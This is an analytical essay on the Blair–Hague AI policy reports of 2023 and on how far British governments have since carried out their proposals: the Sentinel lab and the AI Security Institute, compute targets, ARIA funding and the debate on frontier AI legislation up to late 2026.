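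In the institute's defence, it was a meeting place for many universities with a remit across data science, and nobody had set it up to compete with OpenAI. That helps excuse its staff but does little to answer the criticism, because Britain still lacked the frontier expertise it wanted. But the evidence in the report is thin. A strategy document that ignores language models is a bad sign, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the institute's research. Macon-Cooney and colleagues also used laboratories with small budgets to show that the Turing Institute could not blame its budget, and then used DeepMind's enormous budget to show what Sentinel would need.

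### Do the numbers add up?

The June report set these targets against the government's plans at the time:

| | Existing plan or budget | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators (specialised chips) for researchers | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Exascale supercomputer | by 2026, for £900 million | within a year, renting if necessary |
| Foundation Model Taskforce | £100 million | more, with no figure |
| ARIA | about £200 million a year | at least £2 billion a year |
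| Sentinel | none | no figure, but DeepMind's £1 billion or so a year as a guide |

The figure of 30,000 comes from an estimate by Macon-Cooney and colleagues that 3,000 chips were a tenth of what OpenAI had used to train one model. A tenfold increase would therefore give British researchers enough to match that one training run. On the existing plan, the whole British state would have enough compute in 2026 to train roughly one model like GPT-4, four years after OpenAI did.

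They also projected that if the compute behind the largest models kept doubling every six months, it would grow a millionfold in ten years, since 20 doublings multiply it by 1,048,576. They doubted that this pace would fully hold, with good reason given the cost. If the price of compute halved every two years, as they assumed, it would fall 32-fold over the decade, and training the largest model would still cost about 33,000 times as much as it does today. If GPT-4 cost $60 million, as a witness told Parliament, that would be about $2 trillion.

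Another figure in the report implies slower growth. GPT-4, trained in 2022, used about 200 times as much compute as AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. At that rate, compute doubles about every nine months and would grow about 7,000-fold in ten years. Two programs are a poor basis for a trend, but a difference of a few months in the doubling time changes the forecast more than a hundredfold.

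The faster rate also weakens the case for the proposal. At one doubling every six months, Britain would be as far behind as before about 20 months after a tenfold increase in its compute. Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted regular reviews of the target, which in practice would mean regular and much larger spending. The money would be better spent on studying models than on racing to train them, because testing a finished model takes far less compute.

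They wanted conditions on how this compute was used. Researchers who asked for a large share of the public supply would face outside scrutiny and have to show that they were using it responsibly, an idea from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. Companies selling very large amounts of compute would check who their customers were, as banks do. The government would require or encourage laboratories to report any training run above a threshold, perhaps the size of GPT-4's. A fixed threshold would become outdated, though, because the report predicts that better algorithms will get more out of the same compute.

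The report gives no total cost for its proposals. ARIA and a Sentinel the size of DeepMind would together need about £3 billion a year, at least ten times the report's estimate of what the government was then spending on AI, although ARIA would not have to spend its share on AI. Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted ministers to find money "on the scale of HS2", the high-speed railway, by cutting other commitments, but did not say which. The February report partly addresses the cost by saying that each £1 of public research spending brings in £2.50 of private money. But it acknowledges that the benefits take time, so a chancellor would have to make the cuts first and might well leave office before the returns arrived.

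The breadth of the proposals is a problem, as well as their cost. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge called Britain's £2 billion of AI investment modest by international standards and concluded that the country needed a highly focused strategy. The June report proposes new laboratories combining AI with 15 disciplines, as well as Sentinel, ARIA, the chips and a new look at semiconductors, but does not say which of these to drop if the money runs short.

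### Who wrote the reports, and who paid for them?

In the one-page foreword they signed in June, Blair and Hague ask for the tenfold increase in compute, exascale within a year, the national laboratory and the procurement agency. They do not mention the proposals on the Turing Institute, the AI Council, ARIA's budget or limits on access to compute. Hague's most direct endorsement of those proposals is his name on the paper's cover.

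Blair and Hague's foreword exists in two versions. In the PDF on Hague's website, Britain would work "with its allies" on a model of regulation. In the version on the Tony Blair Institute's website, it would work with the European Union on a model "aligned with US standards". It would be unwise to rely much on Hague's exact words in either.

The PDF's title page lists four authors in alphabetical order, Benedict Macon-Cooney, James Phillips, Luke Stanley and Tom Westgarth, followed by seven contributors. The Spectator calls Phillips, a former Downing Street science adviser, the lead author. In *S&T*, Phillips also counts himself and six colleagues among the co-authors of the February report. Two footnotes in the June report cite his newsletter, one for the claim that British AI relies too much on DeepMind.

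The idea for a second report seems to have come at least partly from the staff. One of the drafters recalls in *AI policy proposals from Tony Blair and William Hague* that the team began thinking about a sequel on AI as soon as the first report came out. Institute staff call Sentinel "our AI safety proposal" in *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, a post for the effective altruism community. None of this suggests that Hague disagreed with what they wrote.

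The institute's funding is a reason for caution. Its best-known backer is the foundation of Larry Ellison, who co-founded Oracle. Oracle sells databases, cloud computing and hospital records systems, and the February report recommends a single national system for health data. The June report thanks staff from DeepMind, Faculty (an AI company) and Graphcore (a British chip designer), and recommends buying supercomputers in a way that stimulates British industry. The February report's plan for university spin-out companies draws on proposals by Benaich, who invests in start-ups.

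These links don't show that anyone paid for a recommendation. Several proposals would burden large technology companies, including compulsory tests, the reporting of training runs and a possible tax on heavily automated industries to pay for retraining. The drafters also consulted academics and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which doesn't sell AI models. The links matter most where the reports recommend buying something, and readers should want a second opinion on those recommendations.

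### Hague's case in 2025

Two years later, Hague made a similar argument about ministers and departments in his foreword to de Minckwitz's *Government in the Age of Superintelligence*, published in June 2025. According to City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*, he wrote that the argument for embracing AI had been won and that the harder task was "reimagining the very structures of government".

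De Minckwitz proposed an Office for Superintelligence, modelled on the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent body that checks the government's financial plans. The new office would advise public bodies and audit how well prepared they were. Every department would have an AI minister, and these ministers would sit on a "superintelligence council" that drew up rolling five-year and ten-year plans. Senior officials would have to take AI training.

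As City AM describes them, neither the office nor the council would do the kind of research planned for Sentinel. This was less of a gap than it would have been in 2023, because the AI Security Institute was now testing advanced models. In 2026 it was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). But the new office would have to get its knowledge of AI from that institute or from the companies, and the quality of that information would limit the quality of its audits. The office would also add a layer of audit to a state that the February 2023 report had criticised for auditing too much.

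Hague (2025) returned to research spending in his column for The Times on 21 October 2025. That year's Nobel prize in economics had gone to Joel Mokyr, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for their work on how innovation drives growth. If they were right, he argued, ministers were wrong to think that building things and spending more would produce growth. He put the eventual cost of HS2 at over £100 billion and imagined spending that on ARIA, better pay for scientists, technical training, lower taxes for young entrepreneurs and free visas for the cleverest people in AI. He contrasted this with the £40 million the government had found for university spin-outs, an amount he said Britain paid in debt interest every three hours.

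The column is the best evidence that Hague himself holds the views on research in the 2023 reports, because he wrote it alone, more than two years after them. It is entirely about growth. He mentions AI only in the line about visas and does not discuss safety or the state's ability to supervise companies.

His contrast between ideas and infrastructure is also too sharp, since supercomputers and laboratories are both infrastructure. In their February 2023 report, Hague and Blair complained that companies wanted about a million square feet of laboratory space in Cambridge when only 10,000 was available, and they called for much faster planning decisions so that people could build more.

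## How much of the programme have British governments carried out?

By December 2026 Britain had a respected public body for testing advanced AI models, which was the main thing the June 2023 report wanted. It had much less computing power than the report recommended, and no AI regulator. The main proposals fared as follows:

| Proposal | Position beforehand | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
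| Taskforce head reports directly to the prime minister | Already so, jointly with the Technology Secretary | No change in 2023 |
| Sentinel, a national AI safety laboratory | None | AI Safety Institute from November 2023, with a smaller budget and no legal powers |
| Dissolve the AI Council | Panel of outside advisers | Government disbanded it in 2023 |
| Wind down the Turing Institute's AI work | National institute for AI | Minister steered it towards defence in 2025 |
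| Exascale computer within a year | Due in 2026 | Labour cancelled it in 2024 and funded a £750 million successor in 2025 |
| 30,000 chips for researchers | 3,000 planned | About 5,400 in the largest machine, running since July 2025 |
| £2 billion a year for ARIA | About £200 million | No increase on that scale |
| AI regulator | Existing regulators, each in its own field | None |

### From taskforce to institute

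Several of these measures were under way before Hague and Blair asked for them. Sunak set up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in February 2023. According to a post launching Hague and Blair's first report that month, the department had "just been set up". The government published its review of Britain's computing needs in March, three months before Hague and Blair's report on AI.

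The June report recommended that the taskforce's head report directly to the prime minister, but the UK government had already promised a direct line. Its *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, published on 24 April 2023, said that the new body would "report directly to the Prime Minister and Technology Secretary". The June report may have left out the Technology Secretary deliberately, but it does not say so. The reporting line was unchanged when Sunak appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair on 18 June, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Blair was still asking for a direct line to the prime minister at an event later that month, published as Chatham House's *Global AI Governance*.

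The taskforce's purpose changed that spring. In April ministers talked mostly about building British capabilities and getting AI into public services, with the first pilots due within six months. By June the priority was safety research ahead of the Bletchley summit, and AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. Ministers told Parliament that they had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, and it became the AI Safety Institute in November. In 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" but kept the abbreviation AISI.

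### Did Hague and Blair bring any of this about?

The turn towards safety is the change they are most likely to have influenced. But the report appeared only five days before Hogarth's appointment, too little time for a government to rethink a taskforce and find someone to run it. Officials may have seen drafts, but they had also heard from AI companies, and that alone could explain the change. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak, and the same month all three signed a public statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

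Chloe Smith, then Technology Secretary, acknowledged the report more clearly than any other minister. In a video for the Chatham House event, she called it "compelling" on the promise of AI and on Britain's need to stay at the forefront. She did not attribute any government decision to it, and some praise would have been expected as a courtesy because the Tony Blair Institute was a partner in the event.

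Matt Clifford, who chaired ARIA, called the February report "important and ambitious" on the day it came out (Clifford (2023)). Two months later he was advising Sunak on setting up the taskforce, and in 2024 Labour commissioned him to write its AI plan. Hogarth had for years written an annual survey of AI with Nathan Benaich, the investor who helped with both Blair–Hague reports. These people plainly shared a diagnosis, but it is much harder to tell who persuaded whom. Hague's long connection with Sunak would have got him a hearing, but it is not evidence that he changed a decision.

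Proposals that the government was not already considering are a better test. Ministers did not fund 30,000 chips, speed up the exascale machine or multiply ARIA's budget by ten. They did disband the AI Council, but they had their own reasons for dropping an old advisory panel when they had a new taskforce. The report had criticised the Turing Institute for missing the rise of language models, but the institute's troubles had a different cause. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's Technology Secretary, pressed it to concentrate on defence and national security.

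The reports' direct influence therefore looks small. They may have mattered more by giving the subject backing from both parties. Labour cancelled much of the Conservatives' spending on AI in 2024 but kept the institute, and it is a reasonable guess that having a former Labour prime minister's name on the original proposal helped.

### How close is AISI to Sentinel?

AISI costs far less than Sentinel would. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a review of progress after one year, puts AISI's settlement in the 2025 Spending Review at £240 million. If that covers the three years for which the Spending Review set day-to-day budgets, AISI gets about £80 million a year, a twelfth of the £1 billion or so that the June report gave as a guide for Sentinel. The drafters thought that having no laboratory would be better than having one too small to matter globally.

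AISI has proved them wrong about the size. By January 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had tested 30 advanced models. It had published a large study of AI's persuasiveness in the journal *Science*, and it chaired an international network on measuring and evaluating AI. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, add that a British industry employing more than 12,500 people has grown up around it to check that AI systems are safe and reliable. Blair and Hague's report was right to expect that a public laboratory would create a market for such services. AISI could do all this on a small budget because it tests other people's models instead of training its own.

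It does less of Sentinel's third task, funding new kinds of AI whose workings people can follow. The government's review lists testing, safety research and work on society's resilience, but no programme to build an alternative to language models.

The more serious difference is that AISI depends on goodwill for access to models. According to Computer Weekly, a Commons committee was worried in 2024 by reports that some developers had not let AISI test their models before release, despite their promises at Bletchley. Access had improved by 2026, when AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, but Anthropic could have refused. Access can also depend on the American government. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) describes temporary American limits on access to Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, apparently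 at the White House's sole discretion.

The June report called for Sentinel to have legal freedoms like ARIA's and, eventually, compulsory membership for the largest AI companies. Labour seemed ready to do some of this. In January 2025 the UK government's formal response to Clifford, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), said that the government intended to make AISI a statutory body and would consult on a law covering the most powerful models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a bill as already being drafted. The review a year later did not mention putting AISI into law. In April 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told MPs in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that nearly all AI should be regulated where it is used. That approach leaves a hospital's chatbot to the health regulators, but does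 little about a model that is dangerous before anyone buys it.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The MPs praised AISI's work but noted that it is not a regulator. They wrote that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, hear about incidents, or prevail when it disagrees with a company about safety. Of the ten gaps they listed, the most important here are the lack of powers to demand access to a model and to halt its release, because without these powers AISI can find a dangerous flaw and still have to rely on the company to act on it.

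### The computers

Hague and Blair wanted an exascale supercomputer by the middle of 2024. In the March 2023 budget the Conservatives promised about £900 million for one and for an AI Research Resource, a pool of computing power for researchers. They later chose Edinburgh as the supercomputer's site. In August 2024 Labour cancelled the Edinburgh machine and £500 million for the research resource, saying that the Conservatives had never set the money aside. Ten months later Labour announced £750 million for a new national supercomputer, also in Edinburgh. The government's 2026 review does not describe this machine as exascale.

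Governments made more progress on the research resource. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, began operating in July 2025 with about 5,400 specialised chips. That is nearly twice the number originally planned for the whole country, but less than a fifth of the number called for in the June report. The shortfall in computing power is smaller than the shortfall in chips, because each Isambard-AI chip is considerably faster than those OpenAI used for GPT-4. In January 2026 ministers also promised to increase the University of Cambridge's computing capacity sixfold by the spring.

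The government's long-term target is to expand public compute twentyfold by 2030, at a cost of £2 billion. Twentyfold growth in five years means doubling about every 14 months. By the June report's estimate, the compute used for the largest models was doubling roughly every six months. The drafters doubted that this pace would fully hold, but if it did, that compute would grow about a thousandfold over the same period. Even at the slower rate implied by the report's other figures, a doubling every nine months, it would grow a hundredfold. Britain would have much more compute than before but be further behind the leading companies. This is a poor result for anyone who wants Britain to train frontier models, but it matters much less for testing them or for ordinary science.

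### Starmer's plan and Hague's impatience

Keir Starmer asked Clifford for an AI plan within days of winning the 2024 election. Clifford's 50 recommendations appeared in January 2025, and the government accepted most of them in full. In their Times article *The New AI Action Plan Offers the UK a Way*, Blair and Hague (2025) said that the plan included "many of the kinds of measures that we have been advocating", but they did not claim authorship.

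They also complained that the election and tight budgets had slowed progress over the previous year. Both remembered from office how strategies "get mangled in the machinery of Whitehall", and they wanted projects funded without the usual Treasury business cases. In its response the next day, the government said that DSIT would "immediately start to develop the business case process" for its new supercomputer.

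By January 2026 ministers had, by their own count, met 38 of the 50 actions. The count gives easy and hard actions equal weight, so publishing a long-term plan for compute counts as much as expanding compute twentyfold. Some of the progress was still substantial. The government and the Wellcome charity had committed up to £600 million to a single point of access for health data, which is close to what the February 2023 report recommended, though it is for researchers. A new recruitment team, which included staff from Google DeepMind, had helped AISI to hire. Ministers had also set aside up to £500 million to back British AI companies.

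That same month, Hague told students in Oxford that the government still had to invest more and move faster. He had a fair case on compute, where Labour spent most of a year cancelling one supercomputer and then paying for another. But the government made its slowest progress on the law, where Hague had not pushed it very hard. In their article a year earlier, he and Blair asked for money, attention from the prime minister and "innovation-friendly regulation", but not for powers for AISI.

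### Burnham's government

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and broke up DSIT within days. His government moved AISI and AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, science to the business department, and digital services to the culture department, according to its *Machinery of Government changes*. ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* reported that Narayan got a seat in the cabinet as AI minister and that the post of technology secretary disappeared.

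Burnham also created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government under Lord Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser. According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, Vallance reports directly to the prime minister and will draw lessons from the Vaccine Taskforce. The taskforce as a whole, however, answers to the Cabinet Secretary and to Narayan. This is closer to what Hague and Blair had in mind in 2023 than the arrangements under Sunak or Starmer, except that the taskforce's job is public services and growth, with safety left to AISI.

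In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Dunlop argues that the break-up was a mistake. Such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, and DSIT had only just recovered from the disruption of being set up. She says the government's digital service struggled to change other departments when it was last part of the Cabinet Office, so being near the prime minister may not help as much as Burnham hopes. But she concedes that DSIT also lacked clout at first. Hague and Blair wanted both a strong department and a strong team in Downing Street, but Burnham has given up the department to get the team.

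The government has been hesitant to legislate. Breese (2026) found in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that it was struggling in October to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government had already turned down a request from more than 70 MPs and peers to back a ban on superintelligence.

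On 19 October, ministers added a clause on AI to their Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the clause is meant to find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it reaches much further. If an energy company used a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based, and ministers could inspect the developer, require tests and punish a refusal. Further regulations and a consultation will settle much of this. If Smith is right, Britain could acquire some of the powers planned for Sentinel through a cyber security bill, with very little debate.

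The bill was still not law on 30 November, when Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The Prime Minister's Office said that the Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Attackers had recently hit the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently with the help of AI, and Burnham ordered a review of every department's defences. The bill toughens the rules for energy, water and health services, but offers only a review of whether they should apply to government services.

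A week later Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Research cited by Smith gives some support to his worry. The Centre for the Governance of AI found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. But Britain's delays occurred without any law on frontier AI, and the rate in the EU, which has one, was only four percentage points higher. On those figures, a British law might mean waiting longer for a few models rather than being cut off.
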